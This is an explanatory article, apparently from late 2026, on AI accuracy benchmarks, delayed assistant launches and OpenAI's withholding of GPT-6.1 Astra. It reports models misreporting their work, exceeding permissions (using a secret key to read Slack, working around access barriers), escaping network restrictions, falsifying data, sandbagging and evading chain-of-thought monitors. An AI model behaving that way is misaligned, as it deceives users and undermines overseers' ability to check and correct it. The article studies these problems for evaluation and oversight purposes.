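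So when Astra failed to give the correct answer, it gave a wrong one about half the time, and otherwise abstained or was partly right. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never abstained. Astra also answered more questions correctly, so its wrong answers as a share of all questions must have fallen by more than 40%. This is strong evidence of a real improvement, from a test whose denominator is public. The test also shows how little the 4.2% covers, since a person who asks Astra something obscure and gets an answer from its memory alone is in a situation much closer to the one that Artificial Analysis tested.

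At the start of November, the leader on net score was Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, with a score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. These two numbers are enough to recover the rest. Let C be the percentage correct and W the percentage wrong:

C − W = 54

W = 0.11 × (100 − C)

Substituting the second equation into the first gives 1.11 × C = 65, so C is about 58.6 and W about 4.6. The remaining 37% of responses were partial or unanswered. The same approach works for Claude Fable 5.1, which had the highest accuracy (68%) and a net score of 46.

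| Share of all questions | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
| Partial or unanswered | 37% | 10% |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | 69% |

Fable 5.1 answered nine more questions in every hundred correctly than Carbon, but it also gave almost five times as many wrong answers. The net score subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a correct one, which suits few real uses. If the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half the credit for a correct one, Fable 5.1 is the better choice. If the penalty is three times the credit, Carbon would score 45 and Fable 5.1 would score 2. Both models might behave differently if told about the penalty.

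A very low hallucination rate is not enough either. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest rate, 4%, but it wasn't among the top three on net score, so its net score was at most about 46. By the same algebra, it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly. It was apparently a cautious model that left more than half of the questions without a full answer.

Scores have changed a lot in a year. When Artificial Analysis introduced *AA-Omniscience* in November 2025, all but three of the models it tested gave more wrong answers than correct ones, and the best net scores were only slightly above zero. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, at 26% or 28% (the announcement gives both), and the rate for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was more than three times as high. The scores probably understate the change, because version 1.1 dropped questions that had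 become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. The list also keeps changing, and on 18 November Google's Gemini 4 Neon followed Carbon, with what Artificial Analysis called a small gain in general ability.

Artificial Analysis had published 600 of the original 6,000 questions, but the evidence suggests that developers did not train on them. Across 86 models, net scores on public and private questions were almost perfectly correlated, and scores on the public questions were on average only 0.2 points lower. If models had memorised the published answers, they should have done noticeably better on those questions.

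### Mistakes in answer keys and grading

As models improve, errors in the tests begin to matter more than the models' own mistakes. OpenAI reviewed the recorded failures on a test involving images and self-harm and found that some were the grader's mistakes, according to *GPT-5.2*, the system card for an earlier model. In a later round of GPT-6 Astra's test with the automatic reviewer, OpenAI found one apparent attempt to get round the block, but a manual check showed that the flag was wrong. When a model has so few real failures, a single wrong flag can change the result.

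If an answer key is wrong on 4% of questions and a model is wrong on a different 2%, the model will appear to be wrong on 6%, and two-thirds of its recorded errors will be errors in the key. Even a perfect model would appear to be wrong on 4%. OpenAI suspects a similar problem with the original HealthBench, which it says is approaching a "noise ceiling" for the most capable models.

Checking the answer key for errors can bias the results if reviewers recheck only the answers marked wrong. Each correction then raises the model's score, and reviewers never find the cases in which the model and the key made the same mistake.

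### From benchmarks to real work

A model can also improve on benchmarks overall but get worse at tasks that resemble real work. GPT-6 Astra scored six points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on Artificial Analysis's overall index, but it scored lower on a test of tasks from 44 occupations, in which graders compare two models' work side by side. Astra took about half as many steps per task as Sol, which may partly explain the lower score.

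On another of the company's tests, which uses multi-week projects with thousands of source files, Astra's analysis was better than GPT-5.6 Sol's but its presentation was worse. On a test of reasoning over professional documents, Astra came first among the models tested but met every criterion in only 31% of its attempts.

Models with equal overall scores can also differ on particular tasks. Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied on the index, but Astra scored seven points higher on Terminal-Bench, which tests complex work done through a computer's command line. A customer choosing between them would do better to try both on the work they need done.

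Language models can also favour their own output, which is a problem for testing because developers often use them as graders. OpenAI, for instance, used GPT-5.4 to grade both its own models and Anthropic's on HealthBench Professional. Nobody has shown that this distorted the scores, but a grader that favours familiar writing could favour models from the same family.

### An update with more errors

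Although accuracy is hard to measure, developers sometimes know that a new version is less accurate and release it anyway. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos* (2026) describes one case. On 7 October, OpenAI gave users of ChatGPT's free and cheapest paid plans a model called GPT-6 Luna. On 29 October, it replaced this model with a version that gives shorter and less flattering answers. In an addendum to the system card, published the same day, OpenAI reported that the new version made more factual errors than the old one on all six of its measures. The company showed the size of the increase only in a chart.

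The health results, for which OpenAI did publish numbers, also got worse. The average answer on HealthBench became 12% shorter, and the length-adjusted score fell from 50.4 to 48.2. On the harder version of the test, it fell from 27.2 to 22.8. Free users now had a worse model than the week before, though it still made fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Luna, the model from August.

OpenAI evidently considered the change in style worth some loss of accuracy. It still warns users that ChatGPT can invent quotations and cite sources that don't exist, according to Engadget's *The biggest limitations of ChatGPT*. Subscribers to the more expensive Plus and Pro plans kept their usual model and got the updated Luna only after using up their GPT-6 message allowance.

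## Google's and Apple's delayed assistants

Google and Apple have both said they held products back partly because the answers were unreliable. OpenAI, by contrast, released its October update of GPT-6 Luna even though it made more factual errors than the version it replaced. Google and Apple had long-established reputations to protect, which OpenAI did not when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022. But executives may also talk about high standards when a product doesn't work yet.

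### Google before and after ChatGPT

Within two weeks of ChatGPT's launch, employees at a Google staff meeting asked whether the company had missed an opportunity. Google already had LaMDA, a conversational language model with similar abilities, but had chosen not to release it to the public. According to a CNBC report reposted by Newsio (2022), chief executive Sundar Pichai and the head of AI, Jeff Dean, answered that mistakes would harm Google more because people have to trust its answers. Billions of people used Google's search engine, while ChatGPT had only just passed a million users. Entrepreneur quotes Dean as saying that Google had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk". He added that Google wanted to put these models into real products.

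This reasoning compares two costs. Suppose that six more months of work would prevent n embarrassing errors, that each error would cost the company r in lost trust, and that the delay would cost it c in lost customers. It should wait if

n × r > c

For example, suppose waiting would prevent 10 errors (n) and cost $100 million (c). If each error would cost a little-known startup $1 million, waiting saves it only $10 million, so it should release its product now. If each error would cost Google $50 million, waiting saves $500 million, so Google should hold back. But a successful rival makes waiting more expensive. If c rises to $1 billion for Google, it should release too, even though its product is no more accurate than before.

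TechRadar's *In the wake of ChatGPT, Google is worried it's behind the times* quotes a Morgan Stanley analyst who worried that language models could take market share from Google and disrupt its position as people's way into the internet.

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, about two months after the staff meeting, without giving a release date. In the same week, Microsoft unveiled a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. In a Bard advertisement, a user asked which discoveries of the James Webb Space Telescope to tell a nine-year-old about. One of Bard's answers was that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, but the Very Large Telescope in Chile had done so in 2004. Fortune (2023) also made an error when it corrected Bard, writing that the Chilean telescope had *discovered* the first such planet in 2004.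 Astronomers had been finding them since the 1990s.

Reuters pointed out the error on 8 February. Shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell that day from $107.64 to $99.37, a drop of 7.68% that wiped out more than $100 billion in market value, according to IOL's *Google's parent company loses more than $100 billion over wrong AI chatbot* (2023). The Reuters report, quoted in Legal Insurrection's *Google Loses $100 Billion in Market Value after Chatbot Incorrectly Answers Question*, also blamed a disappointing company event and fears that Google was losing ground to Microsoft. Microsoft's shares rose 3% on its own announcement, as The Conversation noted, and its Bing demonstration also turned out to contain errors. The fall in Alphabet's share price therefore reflected both the chatbot's error and these other concerns, and nobody can say how much was due to each.

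Google may have held Bard back partly because it was unfinished, since even in February the company had no release date to offer. Executives whose company has fallen behind also have a reason to describe the delay as caution. But Google had a working model in December, and two months later its chatbot was still making factual errors, even in an advertisement that someone had presumably chosen carefully. The main known change between those months was the competition, so I think reputation and rivalry explain Google's timing better than readiness does.

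Mollman (2023) reported that in March, Pichai and Bard's product lead faced more questions from staff and presented Bard as a companion rather than a search tool. That description lowers people's expectations of its answers, which makes errors less damaging. Google later renamed the chatbot Gemini.

### What Google's tests of AI Overviews missed

In May 2024, Google added AI answers to Search, the product whose reputation it had been protecting. These answers, called AI Overviews, are summaries that a language model writes from web pages and appear with the search results. In the first week after the US launch, they recommended eating rocks and putting glue on pizza. Indicator considered other errors more worrying, including misidentified poisonous mushrooms and wrong remedies for a rattlesnake bite.

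Google had tested the feature extensively, according to its own account in *AI Overviews*. Its staff had tried to provoke failures, checked samples of typical queries and run the feature on a share of real searches. But practically nobody had asked Google "How many rocks should I eat?" before. Hardly any serious web page discussed the question, so the software summarised a satirical article that a geological software company had republished. The suggestion to use glue came from a joke on a discussion forum. Tests on typical queries provide little evidence about how the feature will handle questions like these. After the first screenshots spread, people also seemed to be typing nonsense to produce more of them.

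The programmer Simon Willison (2024) wrote at the time that AI companies talk about "screenshot attacks", meaning bugs whose biggest risk is an embarrassing picture. He thought this risk made the errors a significant threat to the reputation of Google Search. An error's effect on reputation depends on how widely people share it, which may have little to do with how often it occurs or how much harm it does. Some of the damage came from screenshots that showed no real error. Google said many of the screenshots were fakes, including ones about leaving dogs in cars and smoking while pregnant.

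Google said that AI Overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, an older feature that displays key information from a web page, but it gave no error rate for either. It reported content policy violations in fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an AI Overview. That figure covers harmful or obscene material, not factual errors in general. At that rate, a billion such queries could produce up to about 140 violations.

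Google kept AI Overviews but restricted where they appeared. It made more than a dozen changes, including detecting nonsensical questions, using less satire and fewer forum posts, and tightening the rules for health questions. It also said it aimed not to show AI Overviews for hard news, where facts have to be current as well as correct.

### How four assistants handled the news

Google did not apply the same restriction to Gemini. In late May and early June 2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, tested it on news questions along with ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Perplexity, an AI search service. For EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions from real audiences to the free version of each assistant, in 14 languages. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers on five criteria:

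- accuracy, including the accuracy of quotations
- sourcing
- separation of opinion from fact
- editorialisation, meaning opinions that the assistant added and the source did not contain
- context

They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, and a problem of any size in 81%. Sourcing was the most common significant problem, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and context at 14%.

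| Share of answers | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

An answer could count toward the 45% for citing no source even if it was entirely true, so the figure is not the share of answers that were false, as is often assumed. Without Gemini, it would be about 34%. When a Radio France journalist asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented a satirical radio sketch as fact and linked to an unrelated video from a British newspaper.

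The results also varied by subject. Journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and in 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war.

There are reasons to be careful with these figures. The broadcasters compete with the assistants for audiences, and their journalists judged how the assistants used their own employers' work. The broadcasters also asked each assistant to use their own organisation's material where possible. Most users don't do this, and it may have led to more sourcing errors. Because every broadcaster asked the same 30 questions, the 2,709 answers are far from independent.

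Counting only the BBC's own ratings, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in an earlier BBC study, published in February 2025, to 37% in the international one. Refusals fell from 3% in the BBC's first round to 0.5% in the international one. Competition pushing companies to answer everything could explain the drop in refusals, but so could better models, which would need to refuse less often.

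Google had perhaps the most to lose of the four companies, yet its assistant, Gemini, did worst. This doesn't fit well with the idea that established companies are more careful. It fits better with the idea that companies are more careful with established products. Google restricted news answers in Search, where people expect to be able to trust what they read, but was less strict with its chatbot.

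The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, it was still citing the 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Markowska (2026) reports in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości* that a Polish readership institute repeated the study and presented similar results in January 2026. By August, Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, was describing chatbots that could get the facts right but failed on context and judgement. None of these figures measures the models now on sale, whose hallucination rates have changed a great deal.

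### Apple's news summaries

Apple's first serious trouble with AI also involved news. Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, summarized iPhone alerts. In December 2024, it showed some readers a false summary, under the BBC's logo, that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, had shot himself. Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025) lists two more false alerts under the same logo, including one that named the winner of the world darts final before the match took place.

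The BBC had good reason to complain, because the errors could damage its reputation as well as Apple's. In BBC research that the EBU cites, 42% of adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors.

Apple replied in January by promising to make it clearer that AI had written the summaries. Critics said this was not enough, and later that month Apple suspended the feature for news. The campaign group Reporters Without Borders demanded that it stay off until there was "zero risk" of inaccurate headlines, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*, but no amount of testing could establish that the risk was zero.

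Apple switched off the summaries only for news and entertainment apps, according to The Decoder's *Apple pauses AI-generated news summaries after serious accuracy issues surface*. It kept them for other apps, in italics and with a warning about mistakes. This is fairly good evidence that reputation affects such decisions separately from whether the software is ready. The software was the same in both cases, but a garbled summary of a friend's message causes no public embarrassment.

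Apple brought back its news summaries in a test version of iOS 26, the iPhone's operating system, in July 2025. MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025) reported that users could choose whether to turn them on and that Apple said it had improved them. Apple still warned users that a summary might change a headline's meaning and told them to verify the information, according to SlashGear's *This Controversial AI Feature Is Back With iOS 26*.

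### The Siri that worked up to 80% of the time

In June 2024, Apple announced a more personal version of its voice assistant, Siri, which was meant to answer questions such as "When is Mom's flight landing?" In Daring Fireball's *Apple Is Delaying the ‘More Personalized Siri’ Apple Intelligence Features* (2025), the Apple commentator John Gruber explains that this is hard because Siri has to find the flight in the user's messages, recognise that the question is about the current trip rather than one from 2019, and look up the flight's status. Someone who relies on a wrong answer could reach the airport three hours late.

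Errors accumulate over steps like these. If each of the three steps works 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole request works about 73% of the time (0.9³). For the request to work 99% of the time, each step has to work about 99.7% of the time.

Apple announced on 7 March 2025 that the features would take longer than it had thought. Soon afterwards, Robby Walker, the senior director in charge of Siri, told his staff that the features worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time, according to a Bloomberg report on the private meeting, reprinted by The Edge Malaysia as *Apple’s Siri chief calls AI delays ugly and embarrassing, promises fixes* (2025). The report doesn't list the tasks Apple tested or define what counted as working, so the implied failure rate of 20% to 33% can't be compared with a hallucination rate.

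Walker said the features weren't ready for the public, "even though our competitors might have launched them in this state or worse". If he was right, Apple was holding itself to a higher standard than its rivals. Willison (2025) thought such frequent failures would be unacceptable in any similar consumer product.

The evidence that the product was unfinished is stronger for Siri than for Bard. Bloomberg reported that Apple had only a barely working prototype when it showed the features in a video. Greg Joswiak, the head of marketing, denied that the demonstration was "demoware", and software chief Craig Federighi said that a first version was running at the time. But in Tom's Guide's *Apple WWDC Interview* (2025), Federighi also said that months of work could not make this version good enough, so Apple had to move to a second architecture. Walker said that other projects might now take priority.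 If Apple had merely feared embarrassment, it could have released the first version with a warning, as it later did with the news summaries.

Willison had also suggested that the delay was about security. An assistant that reads private email and acts on it might follow instructions an attacker had hidden in a message. He called this a hunch, and Apple's executives talked about quality instead.

Competition seems to have affected the announcement more than the release. Gruber believes that without the industry's mania for AI, Apple would have waited another year to announce Apple Intelligence. Instead, it advertised the new Siri as a selling point of the iPhone 16 and then had to admit publicly that the assistant wasn't ready. Rivals' assistants kept improving, but Apple still didn't release the version it had.

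### Siri AI in late 2026

In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Apple's next generation of models would be based on Google's Gemini models. Apple unveiled the result, Siri AI, on 8 June, according to News Anyway's *Siri AI iOS 27 Arrives with Gemini-Powered Upgrade* (2026). When Apple released Siri AI to the public with iOS 27 in September, it still labelled the assistant a beta, and users had to join a waiting list, according to TechRadar's *I finally got Siri AI on my iPhone*. Apple left Siri AI out of the iPhone and iPad releases in the European Union for a reason unrelated to accuracy. In *macOS 27*, Apple blames the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that regulates the largest technology platforms.

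Reviewers generally find Siri AI much better than the old Siri but behind its rivals. In November, Tom's Guide's *Apple’s Siri AI still lags behind Gemini and Alexa+ on Apple HomeView* described Siri AI finding a message about earrings from the reviewer's daughter, listing well-rated restaurants and putting their addresses into a message. But when a colleague of the reviewer used the new Apple TV to ask for scary films suitable for children, it suggested *Alien*, *Poltergeist* and *Seven*. In BGR's *4 Of The Biggest Problems I Have With Siri AI*, Siri answered that a film wasn't showing, while Gemini found it at a cinema ten minutes' drive away.

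These few people's experiences can't show how far the failure rate has fallen since Walker's meeting. They also show how easily a tester can overlook an error. Techlicious' *Is the new Siri really better?*, a review of a test version tried in July, reports never catching Siri inventing an answer and praises it for admitting when it couldn't find something. But when the reviewer asked when a certain contact had last called, Siri replied that there was no record of any call, although that person had phoned several times in the previous few weeks.

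## OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessor at persisting with difficult tasks, but worse at telling users what it had done and at staying within what they had authorised. These problems differed from those of the Siri that Apple had delayed, which often failed to do what people asked.

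GPT-6.1 Astra's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had been on sale for less than four weeks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that in tests the new model was not always honest about which actions it had or hadn't taken, went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this explanation in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports, however, that the model had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes hard.

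The improvement and the failings are probably related. Training that rewards a model for finishing a job can also reward it for getting round access restrictions or falsely claiming to have finished. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes such a trade-off between persistence and unauthorised behaviour.

OpenAI did sell a smaller model of the same generation, GPT-6.1 Sol, and it hoped to train later models from GPT-6.1 Astra's base model. The decision not to release Astra was separate from that month's pause in training. On 20 September, a different research model got through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and queried a public chatbot, and the company stopped training its most capable models until 1 October.

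### False reports and exceeded permissions

A factual error is a false statement about the world, which a user can check against another source. A false report of work is harder to catch because it concerns what the model did. If a model reports that it ran all the tests on a program and they passed, the user can verify this only by rerunning the tests or reading a log of the model's actions, which is work the user wanted to avoid by using the model.

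A model that is right more often can therefore leave its user with more faulty work. Suppose that two models each attempt 100 tasks:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks done properly | 90 | 95 |
| Failures reported as failures | 8 | 1 |
| Failures reported as successes | 2 | 4 |
| Faulty share of the work reported as done | 2.2% | 4.0% |

If a is the model's accuracy and m is the share of its failures that it reports as successes, the last row is

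(1 − a) × m / (a + (1 − a) × m)

Model B fails half as often as model A, but it reports 80% of its failed tasks as done, compared with 20% for model A. The user would have to recheck all 99 tasks that model B reported as done to find the four that failed.

Exceeding authorisation is a different problem, because the result may be exactly what the user wanted. In one of OpenAI's simulations, a user asked GPT-6 Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. The model took a secret key from a running service's settings and used it, without permission, to read Slack messages as that service. A correct diagnosis would still pass an accuracy test. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford, in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, explained that a system pursuing a goal must still use only the means its user has allowed. Some unauthorised actions, such as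 a payment or a deletion, are also hard to undo.

### Testing whether a model reports truthfully

No public scores for GPT-6.1 Astra are known. However, OpenAI described several relevant tests in the system card for GPT-6 Astra and presumably used similar ones on its successor.

One test uses coding tasks that OpenAI picked because they tend to produce dishonest reports. It measures how often a model's final message is misleading, for example by claiming an action the model never took, a check it never made or background work that isn't happening. GPT-5.6 Sol misreported four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. A simpler test uses tasks that would normally require a web search, but makes the search tool unavailable. A model fails if it doesn't disclose this in its final message. GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

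OpenAI ran both tests without the standard instructions that discourage such behaviour in its own products, so users of those products should see fewer false reports. It gives the underlying rates only in charts. A fourfold difference could mean 40% against 10%, or 0.4% against 0.1%. A developer can see from the ratio that a new model is worse than the last one, but a customer needs the rate to decide how much work to recheck.

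OpenAI published how often models took unauthorised actions. It tested them in simulated workplaces with email, messaging, web browsing, and sales and project-management software. It deliberately made the tasks easy to get wrong, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but every task could be completed safely. It ran the tasks with and without a confirmation policy, which is instructions on when the model must stop and ask the user, for example before making a purchase.

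| Misaligned outcomes | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Leaks of data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised messages to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

(Some categories have higher rates than the overall figure, so each category must have its own denominator.)

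The policy removed more than half of GPT-5.6 Sol's misaligned outcomes but only about an eighth of GPT-6 Astra's. The newer model already avoided most of the mistakes that such instructions can prevent, and instructions did little to reduce the rest. A 3% rate on tasks designed to provoke such outcomes is weak evidence of the rate in an ordinary office, but it shows that OpenAI did not require a rate of zero for release.

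Another test, of what models do when they run into a barrier such as an "access denied" message, gives stronger evidence for the same point. GPT-6 Astra looked for a way around the barrier in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that might have stopped the model.

### Replaying 54,000 tasks

OpenAI also simulates a model's deployment inside the company before releasing it. It does this in four steps:

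1. Take a past coding task from an employee and keep the conversation up to the last turn.
2. Have the new model produce that last turn afresh, using the same software as the real product.
3. Have another language model simulate the tools, supplying the responses that files and services would have given. It can run code in a reconstructed copy of the workspace.
4. Have an automatic monitor grade the result for misaligned behaviour, from 0 to 4. Level 3 is behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

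On the 54,218 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 flags at level 3, and GPT-6 Astra received 34. If both models were equally prone to such behaviour and the flags were independent, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times. With a tenth as many tasks, the counts would have been about 7 and 3, a difference that could easily occur by chance. To find out whether a new model is worse in some rare way, a developer therefore needs to test it on a very large number of tasks.

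Milder flags, at levels 1 and 2, were much more common, occurring on 13.6% of tasks for GPT-6 Astra and 19.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says low-severity cases include overstating confidence or success, so some inflated reporting was apparently routine even in the model it released.

The simulation was fairly realistic. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.6 Sol to pick the real record from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. A more serious problem is that the monitor judged each model partly by its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. According to the same system card, GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning. Some of the fall in flags may therefore be due to GPT-6 Astra revealing less, and the published figures can't show how much.

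Models can also behave well because they recognise that they are being tested. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, raised this worry when GPT-6 Astra came out. Apollo Research, an outside group, had three days to test the model. In a simulated research project on the welfare of AI systems, GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. When Apollo asked follow-up questions, GPT-6 Astra sometimes repeated the false claims to a human or withheld a correction. But at its highest effort setting, in 50.6% of samples, its reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence that the model was aligned or misaligned.

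### Release gates and safety cases

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, says the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The document divides a model's life into three stages: research, use by OpenAI's employees, and release to customers. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

OpenAI relies on different protections at each stage. During training, it assumes that the model may misbehave and mainly restricts what the model can reach. Training now takes place without live internet access, a rule OpenAI introduced after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* notes that once employees use a model, it can reach the wider internet, Slack and OpenAI's code. OpenAI then depends more on the model's own behaviour and on live monitoring.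 Customers' computers are not isolated like the training environment either. This explains why poor alignment results could stop a release even though OpenAI had already trained the model and could keep studying it.

OpenAI also says it has introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. To make a safety case that customers can rely on a model's accounts of its own work, a developer would have to give the rate of false reports, explain why that rate is acceptable, show that the test tasks resemble customers' tasks, and answer the objection that the model may recognise when it is being tested. The last two are difficult for any current model.

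It is unclear whether OpenAI ever made a formal argument of this kind for GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI published its first guidelines on safety cases, which it called an "aspirational north star", on 29 September, the day after it announced the decision. The guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. They did not cover release, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Under these guidelines, the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist approve a training run.

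OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out who decides on releases that involve severe risks, such as help with cyberattacks. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. According to the November post, the same group and committee also take part in reviewing models at each stage. The procedure does not include any outside body.

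### How GPT-6.2 Astra passed

OpenAI published the system card for its next top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, seven weeks after it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model was more capable than GPT-6 Astra. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, it scored 5.2 points higher at less than a third of the cost, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

Its alignment results were mixed. According to the system card's summary, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception", which apparently means hiding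 whatever blocked the work.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra even though it was worse than GPT-6 Astra in one form of truthful reporting, less than two months after holding back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of its untruthful reports. There may be a good reason for this. The lapse may have been smaller or easier for users to notice, and GPT-6.2 Astra did not show the same general decline in staying within its authorisation. But the release means that OpenAI can't be requiring a new model to match the old one on every test. Mowshowitz adds that if models are getting better at recognising tests, an unchanged score could conceal a decline.

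Sometimes OpenAI fixes a problem instead of cancelling the model. When it found in testing that GPT-6.2 Astra was easier to trick into helping with high-risk requests, it adjusted what the model refuses.

### Deliberately poor work

A model can also mislead its developer by doing a task worse than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. According to the GPT-6 Astra system card, that model seems able to sandbag when told to in tests, without alerting monitors built to catch it. In another of OpenAI's tests, telling the model that a monitor was reading its chain of thought could make it write a much shorter one. This occasionally let it evade monitors that saw only the reasoning.

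Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI pushed the model to evade its monitors, so it doesn't show how often the model would do this unprompted. The UK's AI Security Institute looked for unprompted sabotage of safety research in a simulated AI company and found none.

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, would be hard to notice. A user can check a false claim of success, but if a model reports that a task was too hard, most people will believe it. A monitor with access only to the failed attempt can't easily distinguish deliberate failure from inability. OpenAI warned that if its models kept getting harder to monitor, it would probably soon have much less confidence in its ability to detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

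### Who should set the standard

Jain said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" and called that bar extremely high, Beaumont reports in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*. OpenAI is not known to have published a numerical threshold for false reports or unauthorised actions. Without one, outsiders can't check how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short, or whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the same standard. A company can also justify almost any decision if it sets its threshold after seeing the results.

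The timing has encouraged suspicion. OpenAI made the announcement a day before its annual developer conference and a White House meeting between President Trump and AI executives. Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop the company from developing new products until a third party approved its safety standards, and OpenAI had just apologised for breaking into Australian government websites, according to Mother Jones. Publicly holding back a model might have helped OpenAI in all of these situations. Some people also suspect that AI companies call their models dangerous as a form of advertising.

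Jackson (2026) doubts this explanation in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*. Investors were already reacting badly to talk of unsafe models, and some users were promising to switch to Anthropic. Political motives better explain why OpenAI publicised the decision than why the company made it, since it could have satisfied an audience in Washington with a promise and still launched the model.

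An ordinary commercial motive is harder to rule out. An assistant that spends money without permission and misdescribes its work is a poor product, and GPT-6 Astra was still new. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, treated the decision as normal business because the model would not have been good for users. If so, OpenAI had both safety and commercial reasons to hold the model back, and the case provides little evidence about what it would do with a model that customers loved but its safety staff distrusted.

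The outside experts the Science Media Centre consulted mostly welcomed the decision. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd that anyone debated it, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell cars whose brakes sometimes fail. But he said the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm. Barez warned that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared may not fix the problem, and that developers need evidence from outside those tests. He called for independent oversight, while Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wanted governments to set enforceable rules. Jackson thought the decision was probably right but that OpenAI should not have been the one to make it, because its competitors might be less careful and all of them profit from having the best model on sale.

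Unlike customers, an independent auditor could record the threshold before the tests, examine the rates that OpenAI publishes only in charts, and use tasks that the developer has never seen. But the auditor would need time and access. Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra and got some useful numbers but no firm conclusion. Barez also worries that companies could capture their evaluators, which is a particular danger if the companies choose and pay them.

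OpenAI has endorsed California bills on independent safety assessments and on standards for AI auditors. It also wants to develop voluntary standards with other frontier developers, with or without government support. Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Its standards would cover its founders' own models, so it could not by itself provide the independence that Barez called for.

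## Anthropic's refusal to supply fully autonomous weapons

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from every customer, but a developer can also sell a model but prohibit particular uses. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude in fully autonomous weapons because it considered the technology too unreliable. The Pentagon responded by banning the company's products from its contracts.

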